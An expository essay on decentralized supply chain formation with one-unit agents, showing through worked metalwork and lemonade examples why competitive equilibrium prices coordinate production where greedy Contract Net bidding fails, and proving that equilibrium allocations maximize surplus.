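# Competitive Equilibrium Prices as a Coordination Signal in Supply Chain Formation with One-Unit Agents

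## Supply chain formation with agents that each make or use one unit

Supply chain formation is the process of deciding which agents take part in multi-stage production, who supplies whom, and on what terms. An agent here is anything that makes its own buying and selling decisions, such as a factory, a freelancer, or a program that bids on its owner's behalf. Supply chain management, the better-known field, deals with how much to make and store and when to ship once the trading partners are settled. In formation, the partners are not yet settled, and one firm's choice of supplier can determine whether another firm takes part at all.

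Forming a supply chain would be only a hard calculation for a planner who knew every firm's costs and could give every firm orders, but there is usually no such planner. Firms keep their costs private, and many have never heard of the companies two steps away in the chain. Economists' standard proposal is to put a public price on every good and let each agent do whatever is best for it at those prices, in the hope that the separate choices add up to a workable production plan. *Decentralized Supply Chain Formation* (Walsh and Wellman, 2003) presents a model small enough to check exactly when they do.

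### Goods, producers and consumers

The model starts from a task dependency network, a directed acyclic graph that links goods to the agents that can make or use them. Circles represent goods and boxes represent agents. An arrow from a box to a circle means the agent can supply one unit of that good, and an arrow from a circle to a box means the agent can use one unit. If a producer needs two units of the same good, two arrows run from that good to the producer.

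A good can be a physical part, a slot on a machine or a finished task. Walsh and Wellman treat tasks as goods because doing a task for one customer uses it up, so if two customers want it, somebody has to do it twice. The ban on cycles means that no agent's output can feed, through any chain of production, into that agent's own inputs. The world economy does have such cycles, since steel goes into the machines that make steel. Walsh and Wellman acknowledge this but reply that real negotiations tend to stay within one industry, where production typically runs in one direction.

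Each producer π has a set of inputs I(π), a single output g(π) that is not among those inputs, and an own cost κ(π). The own cost excludes what the producer pays for inputs and covers labour and wear, or the profit the producer gives up by not using its time for something else. The inputs are complementary, meaning that the producer needs all of them to make its output. A producer makes at most one unit. A consumer c wants one unit of one good and has a value v(c, g) for each good g that it would like. If it would take either a red car or a blue one, owning both is worth no more to it than owning the one it values more.

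An allocation is a subset of the arrows that determines who supplies and who acquires each good. A producer is active if it supplies its output. The allocation is feasible if every active producer has all its inputs and, for every good, the units supplied equal the units acquired. The definition places no conditions on inactive producers, so one may hold an input that it never uses, provided that somebody supplied it. Walsh and Wellman call this a dead end, and it causes a good deal of trouble when auctions search for prices.

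### A car that needs metalwork

Walsh and Wellman illustrate the model with a simplified car industry. Ford and an independent transmission factory both need a job shop that has room for only one of them, so Ford and GM cannot both get their cars. A smaller network has the same difficulty and easier arithmetic.

| Agent | Needs | Makes | Own cost or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | nothing | metalwork | cost 1 |
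| Transmission maker T1 | metalwork | transmission | cost 2 |
| Transmission maker T2 | nothing | transmission | cost 6 |
| Assembler | transmission and metalwork | car | cost 3 |
| Consumer | car | | value 20 |

There is only one unit of metalwork. The assembler needs it to build a car, and T1 needs it to build a transmission. If T1 gets it, the assembler cannot build a car. So the only feasible allocation that produces a car has the job shop supplying the assembler directly while T2 makes the transmission.

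To say how good an allocation is, the model needs a measure of gain. Let p(g) be the price of good g, the same for every agent. An agent's surplus is its gain at those prices:

- for a consumer c that buys g: v(c, g) − p(g)
- for an active producer π: p(g(π)) − (the sum of p(g) over its inputs) − κ(π)

An agent that trades nothing has a surplus of zero, and a producer in a dead end has a negative surplus, because it loses whatever it paid. These formulas add and subtract money directly, an assumption that economists call quasilinear utility. The assumption is somewhat unrealistic, since it makes a dollar worth the same to a struggling firm as to a rich one and rules out a buyer who values the car at 20 but has only 12 to spend.

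Under this assumption, payments cancel when all the agents' surpluses are added together, because in a feasible allocation one agent pays the price of each unit and another receives it. The total surplus is therefore the consumers' values minus the producers' own costs, summed over the allocation. For example, suppose metalwork sells for 2, the transmission for 7 and the car for 15. In the chain that runs through T2, the job shop gains 1, T2 gains 1, the assembler gains 15 − 7 − 2 − 3 = 3 and the consumer gains 5. The total is 10, which equals 20 − 1 − 6 − 3. Other prices would divide the 10 differently without changing the total.

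A surplus-optimal allocation, which the literature calls efficient, is a feasible allocation with the greatest total surplus. Here it is the chain through T2, because every other feasible allocation produces no car and so has a total surplus of at most zero. "Optimal" does not imply fair, since the allocation would still be optimal if the job shop received the entire surplus of 10.

T1 would be the better transmission maker if metalwork were plentiful. With a second job shop like the first, the chain through T1 would cost 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 and yield 13. T2's own cost is three times T1's, so T2 is the right choice only because metalwork is scarce.

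Nobody in the network can see this. In Walsh and Wellman's set-up, each agent knows its own cost or values, the goods it deals in, and where and under what rules to trade them. Whoever runs the trading in a good knows only which agents are interested in it and what they have bid. Walsh and Wellman leave the task of helping agents find the right marketplace to an unspecified search or broadcast service. So the assembler and T1 each know their own need for metalwork, but neither knows about the other's. The job shop sees two customers but doesn't know that one of them hopes to supply the other.

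### Contract Net and the cheapest bid

The obvious way to assemble a supply chain from such agents is to ask for quotes and take the best one. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a similar procedure for sharing out work among computers. A computer with a task to hand out acts as a manager and announces the task, other computers bid, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it ranks highest. The winner may split up the task and act as a manager for the pieces. In Smith's example, a network of sensors maps vehicle traffic without any payments. Sensors offer their services to the nearest manager, and managers choose sensors to cover their area with a suitable mix of types.

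In a supply chain, the natural bid is a price. Walsh and Wellman sum up the pattern common to the many variants of Contract Net. Requests for quotes travel from the consumer back towards the raw inputs, and contracts then form in the opposite direction, with the best bid winning at each level.

When this process runs on the metalwork network and every agent quotes its exact cost, the consumer asks for a car. The assembler asks for a transmission and metalwork, and T1 also asks for metalwork so that it can bid for the transmission contract. The job shop quotes 1 to both. T1 adds its own cost of 2 and quotes 3, and the assembler chooses it over T2, which quotes 6. The assembler then expects to pay 3 for the transmission and 1 for the metalwork, adds its own cost of 3, and offers the consumer a car for 7.

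That 7 counts the same unit of metalwork twice. T1 uses the metalwork to make its transmission, so none is left when the assembler goes back to the job shop for its own unit. If the assembler has already promised the car, the plan is infeasible. If it gives up, the allocation is technically feasible again, with the assembler at a dead end holding a transmission, but the job shop and T1 have spent 3 between them and no car is made. Total surplus is −3, when 10 was available.

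Everyone quoted honestly, and the assembler chose sensibly given the quotes it had heard. The problem was that T1's quote included the cost of making the metalwork, which is 1, but left out what the rest of the chain loses when T1 uses it up.

The failure also depends on timing. If the assembler had secured the metalwork before looking for a transmission, T1 could not have made one, T2 would have won by default, and the correct chain would have formed. But the protocol does not favour that order, and a rule such as "buy the contested input first" does not help an assembler that does not know what T1 makes its transmissions from.

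Walsh and Wellman make the same point with a larger network that they name GREEDY-BAD. It has seven producers and one consumer, who values the final good at 15. Two producers compete to make an intermediate good. Producer a6 needs three inputs that cost 1 each, so it can quote 3. Producer a5 needs one input that costs 5 and another that costs 1, so it quotes 6. The greedy choice is therefore a6, but a6 and the last producer in the chain both need the only unit of one good, so the chain can't be completed through a6. The surplus-optimal chain goes through a5 and yields a surplus of 15 − 7 = 8.

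Contract Net's inventors knew that local choices could go wrong. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) gives an example in which two managers, A and B, choose between contractors X and Y. A rates X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8, while B rates X at 0.8 and Y at only 0.2. Both managers want X, but the overall result is better if A takes Y, which gives ratings of 0.8 and 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.2. Finding such improvements in general would require exchanging a great deal of information before every award. Davis and Smith accepted this loss and reported that it did not seriously hurt performance in a small set of experiments.

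That was probably right for their purposes. In their example, the worst outcome is that B gets a poor contractor. Smith's computers could also win two contracts at once and do them one after the other, so a clash caused little more than delay. Smith recommended the protocol for problems that break up into fairly independent subtasks. A supply chain with a scarce input is different because the job shop has no second slot to offer later, and an assembler that loses one input has no use for the other.

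Walsh and Wellman note that if the network is a tree, so that no two branches need the same unit, Contract Net's greedy selection with honest quotes finds the surplus-optimal allocation. They add that it still does so when producers in a tree need several units of one input, a case in which their own auctions can do badly. Their criticism applies to the basic protocol, which has no lookahead or backtracking. An assembler that could cancel T1's contract and turn to T2 would easily repair the metalwork chain. In a large network, though, cancelling one contract can disrupt many others, and the repair becomes a search through the whole chain. Walsh and Wellman point out that finding any feasible supply chain is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

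The protocol is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a way for language-model agents to divide work. A manager agent broadcasts a task, the others reply with an estimated completion time, a confidence level and the resources they need, and the manager picks a winner. The manager would not learn from this exchange that the winning bidder is counting on a resource the manager also needs.

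### Markets as a way of programming

Walsh and Wellman instead let the price of metalwork rise until only one of the two would-be users will still buy it. Wellman had been working towards this for a decade. His 1992 conference paper introduced WALRAS, a system named after Léon Walras, the nineteenth-century French economist who first imagined an economy as a set of connected markets in balance. A programmer lists the goods and sets up agents that produce or consume them, and WALRAS runs one auction per good. Agents send each auction a schedule of how much they would buy or sell at each price, the auction posts a price at which supply equals demand, and agents revise their bids as other prices change. The auctions do not coordinate with one another, and agents need no information about other agents.

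The 1992 paper already used the term "market-oriented programming" for this approach. *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) defined it as solving a resource allocation problem by computing the competitive equilibrium of an artificial economy. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices and a feasible allocation in which each agent's part is its best choice at those prices.

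Both papers used a freight problem as their test case. Two shippers each have to move 10 units of cargo between the same two places, in opposite directions, over a small network of links that grow more expensive as traffic increases. Their routes can overlap on one link, so neither can plan well alone. When Wellman added carriers that sell space on each link, the auctions settled on the routing that a central planner with full information would have picked, at a total cost of 1,136. They came within 1 per cent of the right cargo movements after 72 rounds of bidding. When the carriers charged only their average cost, which doesn't reflect the congestion each shipper causes for the other, the total was 1,143. That gap is under 1 per cent, so the example is better evidence that prices can coordinate the shippers than that this problem badly needed them.

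Cargo in those papers is divisible, so a shipper can send 3.7 units one way and the rest another. Wellman listed discrete movements among the things a more realistic version would have to handle. The issue became pressing in supply chains. In *A Market Protocol for Decentralized Task Allocation* (1998), agents trade tasks at auction prices within a hierarchical task dependency network. *Efficiency and Equilibrium in Task Allocation Economies with Hierarchical Dependencies* (Walsh and Wellman, 1999) then bounded how much surplus an approximate equilibrium can lose, and added a final phase in which producers can back out of contracts for inputs they turn out not to need. The rest of this analysis builds on the 2003 paper, with its proofs and fuller set of simulations.

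### Why one unit matters

One-unit agents make all-or-nothing choices. If the agents in the metalwork network could run at half capacity, the job shop's output could be split, with half going to T1 to make half a transmission and half to the assembler to make half a car. The total surplus would be half of 20, minus 1 for the metalwork, 1 for T1 and 1.5 for the assembler, or 6.5. A whole car yields 10, so ruling out fractions does not reduce the surplus in this case.

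With divisible goods and no economies of scale, economists can prove under fairly mild conditions that balancing prices exist, and WALRAS relies on that result. That proof fails when goods come in whole units and some producers need several inputs at once, and some of these networks have no balancing prices.

The one-unit assumption makes each agent's decision simple. At any given prices, a producer has two sensible options: buy all its inputs and produce, or buy nothing. It can choose by checking whether its output sells for more than its inputs and own cost together. The assumption also describes much real contracting fairly well. For example, a job shop gives each production slot to a single customer, and customers buy whole gearboxes.

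Some factories that seem to violate the one-unit assumption can still be modelled as several agents. A factory that can make five units becomes five producers that make one each. Their costs may differ, so the model can represent a factory whose later units cost more than its earlier ones. It cannot represent a factory where one expensive set-up makes every further unit cheap, because five separate producers cannot share a set-up cost. A factory that can make either of two products also needs extra agents. In the car example, the independent factory could make transmissions for Ford or for GM, so Walsh and Wellman had it sell its capacity as a good and added two subcontractors, each turning that capacity into one kind of transmission.

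The model can also represent quality and delivery date by treating each combination as a separate good, but this multiplies the number of goods. A part with ten possible delivery dates and ten grades of steel becomes a hundred goods. The model does not cover software or information, because one copy can serve any number of users, so requiring units supplied to equal units acquired does not capture scarcity. It also does not cover suppliers who sign a contract and then fail to deliver.

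Later work relaxes the limits on producers. Cerquides, Endriss and colleagues (2007), in *Bidding Languages and Winner Determination for Mixed Multi-unit Combinatorial Auctions*, let agents bid on transformations, which are offers to turn one bundle of goods into another, so a producer is no longer limited to one unit of one output. A single auctioneer must then choose which bids to accept and find an order in which to carry them out. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, keep pricing decentralised and study AI agents that combine computing services with deadlines. They ask what shape the dependencies among services must have for prices to coordinate the agents exactly, which is close to the question Walsh and Wellman asked about car parts.

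## Competitive equilibrium prices and the information they carry

At prices of 2 for metalwork, 7 for a transmission and 15 for a car, every agent in the chain through T2 gains. The chain would still not form by itself, because T1 could also profit. It could buy metalwork for 2, spend 2 of its own and sell a transmission for 7, a gain of 3. T1 and the assembler would then both try to buy the job shop's only unit, while T1 and T2 would both offer a transmission to an assembler that needs only one. Prices that organise a supply chain must make the right agents willing to take part without making it profitable for others to join.

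### The conditions for an equilibrium

In Walsh and Wellman's price system, the prices p(g) are nonnegative, anonymous (the same for every agent) and linear (two units cost twice as much as one). Each agent treats the prices as fixed, ignoring the possibility that its own purchase might raise them.

In a competitive equilibrium the allocation is feasible and each agent's part is its best choice at the prices. For one-unit agents, making the best choice comes down to four conditions:

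- An active producer π does not lose money: p(g(π)) − (the sum of p(g) over its inputs) − κ(π) ≥ 0.
- An idle producer could not make money: the same expression is ≤ 0, and the producer buys no input that has a positive price.
- A consumer c that gets good g has v(c, g) − p(g) ≥ 0, and no other good would give it a larger surplus.
- A consumer c that gets nothing has v(c, g) − p(g) ≤ 0 for every good g.

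The condition on idle producers rules out dead ends, except where the unused input was free. Under the condition on served consumers, a buyer may have to receive a good it values less. If a consumer values a red car at 20 and a blue one at 17, and the prices are 16 and 12, its surplus would be 4 from the red car and 5 from the blue one, so an equilibrium at those prices must give it the blue car.

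The equilibrium conditions allow an agent to be either active or idle when trading would give it a surplus of exactly zero. For a producer that would just break even, for example, both are best choices.

### Prices for the metalwork network

The prices of metalwork, a transmission and a car are m, t and c. The surplus-optimal allocation uses T2 and leaves T1 idle, so the five agents give five conditions. The last column of the table shows what each agent would gain by taking part at m = 5, t = 6.5 and c = 16.

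| Agent | Part | Condition | Gain at m = 5, t = 6.5, c = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | active | m ≥ 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| T1 | idle | t − m − 2 ≤ 0 | 6.5 − 5 − 2 = −0.5 |
| T2 | active | t ≥ 6 | 6.5 − 6 = 0.5 |
| Assembler | active | c − t − m − 3 ≥ 0 | 16 − 6.5 − 5 − 3 = 1.5 |
| Consumer | buys the car | c ≤ 20 | 20 − 16 = 4 |

T2 will not work for less than 6, so a transmission must cost at least 6. At that price, T1, whose own cost is only 2, would profit from making a transmission if metalwork cost less than 6 − 2 = 4. Metalwork must therefore cost at least 4 to keep T1 out. The assembler then pays at least 6 for the transmission and 4 for the metalwork, adds its own cost of 3, and needs at least 13 for the car. The consumer would pay up to 20, which is 7 more than that minimum.

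The job shop can supply metalwork for 1, but the equilibrium price of metalwork is never below 4 because T1 could also use the unit. T1 can turn metalwork into a transmission at a further cost of 2, and T2 can make a transmission for 6, so the metalwork is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to T1. When a transmission costs 6, the assembler could pay up to 20 − 3 − 6 = 11 for metalwork before the car stopped being worth building. At that transmission price, the price of metalwork therefore lies between 4, its value to T1, and 11, its value to the assembler, which gets the unit.

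Adding a second job shop makes the chain through T1 the best one. T2 then stays out only if t ≤ 6, and T1 takes part only if m ≤ t − 2, so m ≤ 4. The equilibrium price of metalwork is therefore at least 4 when one unit is available, but between 1 and 4 when there are two.

At prices of 5, 6.5 and 16, every agent has a strict best choice. T1 would lose 0.5 by producing, so it withdraws. It needs only its own cost and the prices of the two goods it deals in to make that decision. T1 does not know that the assembler exists. This lack of knowledge caused the chain to fail under Contract Net, but it does no harm here because the price of metalwork already reflects the value of the rival use.

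The four active agents gain 4, 0.5, 1.5 and 4, for a total of 10, the largest surplus the network allows. Walsh and Wellman prove that every competitive equilibrium allocation maximizes total surplus. Equilibrium prices can divide the 10 in quite different ways. With metalwork at 4, a transmission at 6 and a car at 13, the consumer gains 7 and the job shop 3. With metalwork at 11, a transmission at 6 and a car at 20, the job shop gains all 10. The job shop gains at least 3 in every equilibrium because it owns the only scarce slot.

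Prices at the very edge of the allowed range can create ties that the agents don't have the information to break correctly. At 4, 6 and 13, T1, T2 and the assembler all break even. These are equilibrium prices for the chain through T2, but T1 would do equally well by buying metalwork, and then there would be two buyers for one unit. The prices 5, 6.5 and 16 leave some margin. Each could be wrong by almost 0.25 in either direction without changing any agent's choice.

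Transmission and metalwork prices also constrain each other in a way that is peculiar to networks with complementary inputs. A higher transmission price t raises the minimum metalwork price needed to keep T1, a transmission seller, out of the market, which is t − 2. It also lowers the most the assembler can pay for metalwork, which is 17 − t, because the assembler buys both inputs. At a transmission price of 6, metalwork can cost anything from 4 to 11. At 8 the range shrinks to 6 to 9, and at 9.5 the only possible price is 7.5. Above 9.5, no metalwork price supports an equilibrium.

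### Bids, discounts and packages

Equilibrium prices are easily confused with bids and price quotes. A bid is one agent's offer, such as the 3 that T1 asks for a transmission under Contract Net. The equilibrium price of 6.5 is no agent's cost and need not be any agent's offer, since T2 would have accepted 6. In Walsh and Wellman's auctions, agents submit bids and each auction returns a price quote, the price that would result if bidding stopped then. The quote is anonymous because every bidder sees the same one, but it may be far from equilibrium while bidding continues.

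Personalised prices, which depend on who is buying, would not solve the metalwork problem. A price of 5 for T1 would keep it out, and a price of 2 for the assembler would let it buy the metalwork. But the job shop would earn more by selling to T1, so selling to the assembler would no longer be its best choice.

Economists who study trading networks let each possible trade between a buyer and a seller have its own price, so this problem arises there in general form. *Decentralized Convergence to Equilibrium Prices in Trading Networks* (Lock, Evans and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a coffee supply chain in which farms can sell beans to a roaster or directly to shops. When the goods already exist and agents only exchange them, allowing separate prices makes little difference. A proof in *The Structure of Equilibria in Trading Networks with Frictions* (2018) takes any equilibrium with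 different prices for the same object and resets the price of every trade that does not happen to the highest price for that object. No agent's choice changes, because a seller with one object sells to whoever pays most.

The same reasoning applies to the metalwork network, even though production takes place there. If T1 and T2 each had their own transmission price, the assembler would buy from T2 only if T2's price were no higher than T1's. T2 needs at least 6, so T1's price would also be at least 6, and the metalwork price T1 faces would have to be at least 4. The job shop would then sell to the assembler only if the assembler paid at least that price. Separate prices therefore do not change the floor of 4.

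In the model of Lock and colleagues, each trade has a buyer's offer and a seller's offer, and the trade goes ahead if the two are equal. In *Decentralized Dynamics in Trading Networks*, Finster, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) compare this arrangement with one public price per trade. They find that when buyers and sellers adjust separate offers in small steps, the offers can cycle arbitrarily close to equilibrium prices while the agents keep losing surplus, and smaller steps do not prevent this. The ties in the metalwork network suggest that indivisible goods make this possible because an agent that is almost indifferent changes its whole decision when a price moves slightly, and its partners then have to change theirs.

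Finally, we set aside package, or bundle, prices. In a linear price system, a package must cost the sum of its parts. If a transmission costs 6.5 and a unit of metalwork costs 5, a broker could not offer the assembler both for 9. Package prices are more flexible, but there can be a great many of them. Three goods can form seven packages, and thirty can form more than a billion.

### Signals along a lemonade chain

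In the metalwork network, one price keeps one agent out. The flow of information in both directions is easier to see with several agents at each stage. *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain* (Babaioff and Nisan, 2004) uses the example of a lemonade business in which pickers pick lemons, squeezers turn one lemon into one glass of juice, and consumers want one glass each.

| Pickers' costs | Squeezers' costs | Consumers' values |
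|---|---|---|
| Alice 3 | Bob 1 | Chris 12 |
| Ann 6 | Barb 3 | Carol 11 |
| Abe 7 | Boris 6 | Cindy 7 |

The lowest-cost picker and squeezer can serve the consumer who values a glass most, for a surplus of 12 − 3 − 1 = 8. The next picker, squeezer and consumer in the table add 11 − 6 − 3 = 2. A third glass would lose 6, because it would cost 7 + 6 = 13 to make and Cindy values it at 7. The best plan is therefore to make two glasses, for a total surplus of 10.

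This is a task dependency network with two goods, lemons and juice, and the squeezers are producers with one input. Let l be the price of a lemon and j the price of a glass of juice. The equilibrium conditions are:

- Alice and Ann pick and Abe does not, so 6 ≤ l ≤ 7.
- Bob and Barb squeeze and Boris does not, so 3 ≤ j − l ≤ 6.
- Chris and Carol buy and Cindy does not, so 7 ≤ j ≤ 11.

In equilibrium, lemons must cost between 6 and 7. Juice must cost at least 6 + 3 = 9 for Ann and Barb both to break even, and at most 11 for Carol to buy. The minimum price of juice rises with the price of lemons, so if lemons cost 7, juice must cost at least 10. Lemons at 7 and juice at 9 are therefore not equilibrium prices.

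Nobody in the chain knows all nine numbers, so nobody could write down all three lines. Babaioff and Nisan have a separate server run each market and pass on running totals. The lemon server lists the pickers' costs in rising order, 3, 6, 7. These are the costs of the first, second and third lemons, and they form the supply curve for lemons. The server sends this list to the squeezing server, which adds its own list, 1, 3, 6, entry by entry. The sum, 4, 9, 13, is the supply curve for juice, which the juice server can compare with what consumers will pay.

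Demand information travels the other way, starting with the juice server, which sends the consumers' values, 12, 11, 7, to the squeezing server. The squeezing server subtracts the squeezers' costs and gets 11, 8, 1, the most that each successive lemon is worth after paying for squeezing. These values give the lemon server a demand curve for lemons, even though it has never dealt with consumers. The squeezing server can also find the demand for squeezing by subtracting the lemon costs from the juice values, which gives 9, 5, 0.

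| Market | Supply | Demand | Demand minus supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemons | 3, 6, 7 | 11, 8, 1 | 8, 2, −6 |
| Squeezing | 1, 3, 6 | 9, 5, 0 | 8, 2, −6 |
| Juice | 4, 9, 13 | 12, 11, 7 | 8, 2, −6 |

The last column is the same in every row because each entry is the consumer's value minus every cost in the chain. Moving a cost from the supply side of one market to the demand side of another doesn't change that difference. So each server can tell from its own two lists that two units are worth trading. If the servers disagreed, some lemons would be supplied but not squeezed. Babaioff and Nisan prove that the servers agree in a straight chain of any length.

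The price ranges can be read off the same table. When two units trade, the price in each market must be at least the second supply entry and the third demand entry, and at most the third supply entry and the second demand entry. For lemons this means at least 6 and 1, and at most 7 and 8, so 6 to 7. For juice it means at least 9 and 7, and at most 13 and 11, so 9 to 11. (Babaioff and Nisan go on to charge agents amounts that make honest bidding worthwhile, which is a separate matter from these equilibrium prices.)

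Now suppose Ann moves away. Two glasses are still worth making, because Abe can replace her at a cost of 7 and the second glass still yields 11 − 7 − 3 = 1. Abe picks only if lemons sell for at least 7, so juice must cost at least 7 + 3 = 10. No idle picker remains to hold the lemon price down, so the upper limit now depends on Carol, who pays at most 11 for juice. Barb needs 3 for squeezing, so a lemon can cost at most 8. The price range becomes 7 to 8 for lemons and 10 to 11 for juice.

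Suppose instead that Ann stays and Carol's value for lemonade drops from 11 to 8. A second glass would now cost 9 and be worth 8, so only one gets made. Carol stays out only if juice costs at least 8, and Barb stays idle only if j − l ≤ 3, so lemons must cost at least 5. Ann stays idle only if l ≤ 6, which together with Barb's condition means juice costs at most 9. The price of lemons falls to between 5 and 6, and the price of juice to between 8 and 9.

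| Case | Glasses | Lemon price | Juice price | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 to 7 | 9 to 11 | 10 |
| Ann leaves | 2 | 7 to 8 | 10 to 11 | 9 |
| Carol's value falls to 8 | 1 | 5 to 6 | 8 to 9 | 8 |

When Ann leaves, the minimum equilibrium price of juice rises, so the pickers' supply problem affects the drinkers. When Carol's taste changes, Ann stops picking, though she may never have heard of Carol. But the equilibrium price ranges overlap, so a shock need not move every price. If juice cost 10.50 before Ann left, it could still cost 10.50 afterwards, and Chris and Carol would notice no change.

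These movements follow a general pattern. *Competitive Equilibrium and Trading Networks*, by Candogan, Epitropou and Vohra, shows that a new buyer raises the equilibrium price of every existing trade or leaves it unchanged, provided that every agent's preferences are fully substitutable. Roughly, this means that when one thing an agent buys gets cheaper, the agent never wants more of its other purchases and never wants to sell less. If a fourth drinker with a value of 13 joined the lemonade chain, she would displace Carol and push the price of juice up to a range of 11 to 12, but lemons would stay at 6 to 7 and the squeezers would keep the increase. *Trading Networks with Bilateral Contracts* (2015) has a related result for sets of contracts that no chain of firms would want to rearrange. A new seller shifts these outcomes in favour of the final buyers and against the original sellers, and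 the loss of a seller does the reverse. Ann's departure fits this result, since the lowest equilibrium price of juice rises and Alice gets more for her lemon.

The lemonade squeezers satisfy full substitutability because each has only one input. The assembler in the metalwork network does not, because a cheaper transmission makes it more willing to buy metalwork. Candogan and colleagues' result therefore gives no guarantee about how shocks spread through that network.

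Lock and colleagues simulated markets in which buyers and sellers each trade one unit of a single kind of good. After negotiations settled, they changed the values of some agents at random and counted how many agents had to revise their offers. When they changed the values of a quarter of the agents, roughly half or more had to revise. Larger changes spread further, though the market settled again much faster than the first time. These markets had no producers between buyers and sellers, so the experiment measures how a shock spreads among competitors more than how it travels through stages of production.

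### How much a price has to convey

The idea that prices carry this kind of information is much older than the models. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the economic problem of society is to use knowledge that no single mind possesses, such as which machine is idle or which ship has space on its return trip. His best-known example is tin. Tin may become scarcer because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone, and Hayek thought it very significant that the cause does not matter. People who use tin need to know only that some of it is now worth more elsewhere, and a higher price is enough to make them economise.

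The lemonade chain is similar to the tin example. If Ann leaves, the price of a lemon rises to between 7 and 8, and Abe starts picking. If Ann stays but a cook arrives who would pay 7.50 for a whole lemon, three lemons are worth picking, the price range becomes 7 to 7.50, and Abe also starts picking. A price of 7.20 is possible in both cases. Abe cannot tell from it whether a rival has left or a customer has arrived, but he does not need to, because picking a lemon is right either way.

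The prices also leave out much of what the agents know. In the original chain, the ranges depend on only four of the nine private numbers: Ann's 6, Abe's 7, Barb's 3 and Carol's 11. Neither range would change if Boris's cost were 60 instead of 6, or if Cindy's value were 2 instead of 7. Hayek called this the price system's economy of knowledge and compared producers to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

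Hayek conceded that the adjustments are probably never perfect, and was still impressed that people move in the right direction. Moving in the right direction is enough for tin users, who can use a little less, but one-unit agents must trade a whole unit or nothing. If the price of metalwork is slightly too low, T1 buys the whole unit and the car isn't built.

Hayek also argued that even a single planner who held all the data would have to attach a numerical index, in effect a price, to each scarce resource to avoid solving the whole problem again at every small change. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved a strong form of this claim in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*. They showed that any method by which agents with private information find a surplus-optimal allocation also reveals prices that support it, even if no one mentions a price.

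The case of one unit and two possible users shows why. Suppose a transmission sells for 6 and a car for 20, so that metalwork is worth 11 to the assembler and 4 to T1. They exchange messages in any language, and the assembler ends up with the metalwork. The messages usually won't reveal the exact values. An eavesdropper might conclude only that metalwork is worth at least 9 to the assembler and at most 5 to T1. Each agent answered using only its own value, so any pair of values within those limits would have produced the same messages, including 9 for the assembler and 5 for T1. If T1's value could have been as high as 10, the same messages would sometimes have given the metalwork to the wrong agent. A method that always chooses the right agent must therefore leave no overlap between the limits. Any number between them, such as 7, is a price at which the assembler buys and T1 does not.

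Nisan and Segal's general proof follows the same steps with many agents and whole allocations. Let u(i, k) be agent i's value for allocation k, which for a producer is minus its cost. They allow a separate price p(i, k) for every agent and every allocation. A chosen allocation k and these prices support each other if, for every other allocation k′:

- u(i, k) − p(i, k) ≥ u(i, k′) − p(i, k′) for every agent i, so nobody would rather have k′ at its price;
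- the sum of p(i, k) over all agents is at least the sum of p(i, k′), so whoever collects the payments would not rather have k′ either.

The proof constructs prices by setting p(i, k) to zero for the chosen allocation k and p(i, k′) to the largest amount by which agent i could prefer k′ to k, given the messages. Each agent then accepts k. Total payments cannot be larger at k′ than at k, because then some set of values consistent with the messages would make k′ the better allocation, and the method would have chosen wrongly. The proof assumes that everyone reports honestly, so the need for prices here has nothing to do with incentives.

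In a survey chapter, Segal describes the result as a formal version of Hayek's insight. Its prices are much more complicated than Hayek's, though, because they can differ between agents and the price of a package need not be the sum of its items' prices. Nisan and Segal show that efficiently allocating L different items between two agents whose values may take any form requires revealing one agent's price for each of the 2^L − 1 packages, which is as much information as a full description of one agent's preferences. Selling all the items as one lot guarantees half of the best possible surplus, but guaranteeing more than half with 30 items would require the agents to exchange at least 155 million bits. If every agent regards the items as substitutes, however, one anonymous price per item is enough.

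A supply chain of one-unit agents avoids the explosion for a different reason. Once a producer's inputs are known, its preferences reduce to one number, its own cost. The five agents in the metalwork network could each send a planner one number, which takes little more communication than announcing three prices. So the case for prices in small networks is that no one has to collect the costs and the map of who needs what in one place, rather than that prices save messages.

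Babaioff and Nisan's scheme does reduce the load on any one server in bigger chains. With t goods and n agents in each market, a central planner would have to collect on the order of t × n bids, while each server in their scheme handles on the order of n numbers. In a leaner version they also give, only the juice server compares supply with demand. It computes that two glasses should be made and sends back that quantity along with 11, the most a glass may cost to supply. The squeezing server subtracts Barb's 3 and passes the quantity 2 and the new limit of 8 to the lemon server. With a search that halves the possible quantities at each step, a market of a thousand agents needs about ten rounds of questions to find how much to trade, without anyone sending a whole supply curve.

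Nisan and Segal base much of their analysis on verifying an allocation, which is simpler than finding one. An all-knowing outsider announces an allocation with its prices, and each agent checks its own part and accepts or rejects. For the metalwork network, the outsider would announce the chain through T2 and the prices 5, 6.5 and 16. The job shop, T1, T2, the assembler and the consumer would each check one inequality from the table. If all five accept, the chain is surplus-optimal, although each has seen only its own line of the table.

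## Why an equilibrium allocation is feasible and surplus-optimal

Every competitive equilibrium allocation is feasible by definition. Walsh and Wellman prove in two steps that it also has the greatest total surplus, so the five agents in the metalwork network can confirm that a chain is surplus-optimal by checking only their own gains.

### The proof

First, payments cancel, as they did in the metalwork network, so the agents' surpluses add up to the total surplus in any feasible allocation, whatever the prices.

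The prices matter little at this step, as the lemonade chain shows. Suppose Alice and Ann pick, Bob and Barb squeeze, and Chris and Carol drink, but lemons cost 100 and juice is free. The pickers gain 97 and 94, the squeezers lose 101 and 103, and the drinkers gain 12 and 11, so the total is still 10.

The second step uses the agents' choices. Let H(a, p) be the largest surplus that agent a can get at prices p. Only choices that the agent could carry out count, so a producer cannot sell its output without acquiring its inputs. An agent that does best by staying out has H(a, p) = 0. Now let X be an equilibrium allocation with prices p, and let Y be any other feasible allocation. In X every agent gets exactly H(a, p). In Y, valued at the same prices, no agent can get more than that. So

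total surplus of Y = sum of surpluses in Y ≤ sum of H(a, p) = sum of surpluses in X = total surplus of X.

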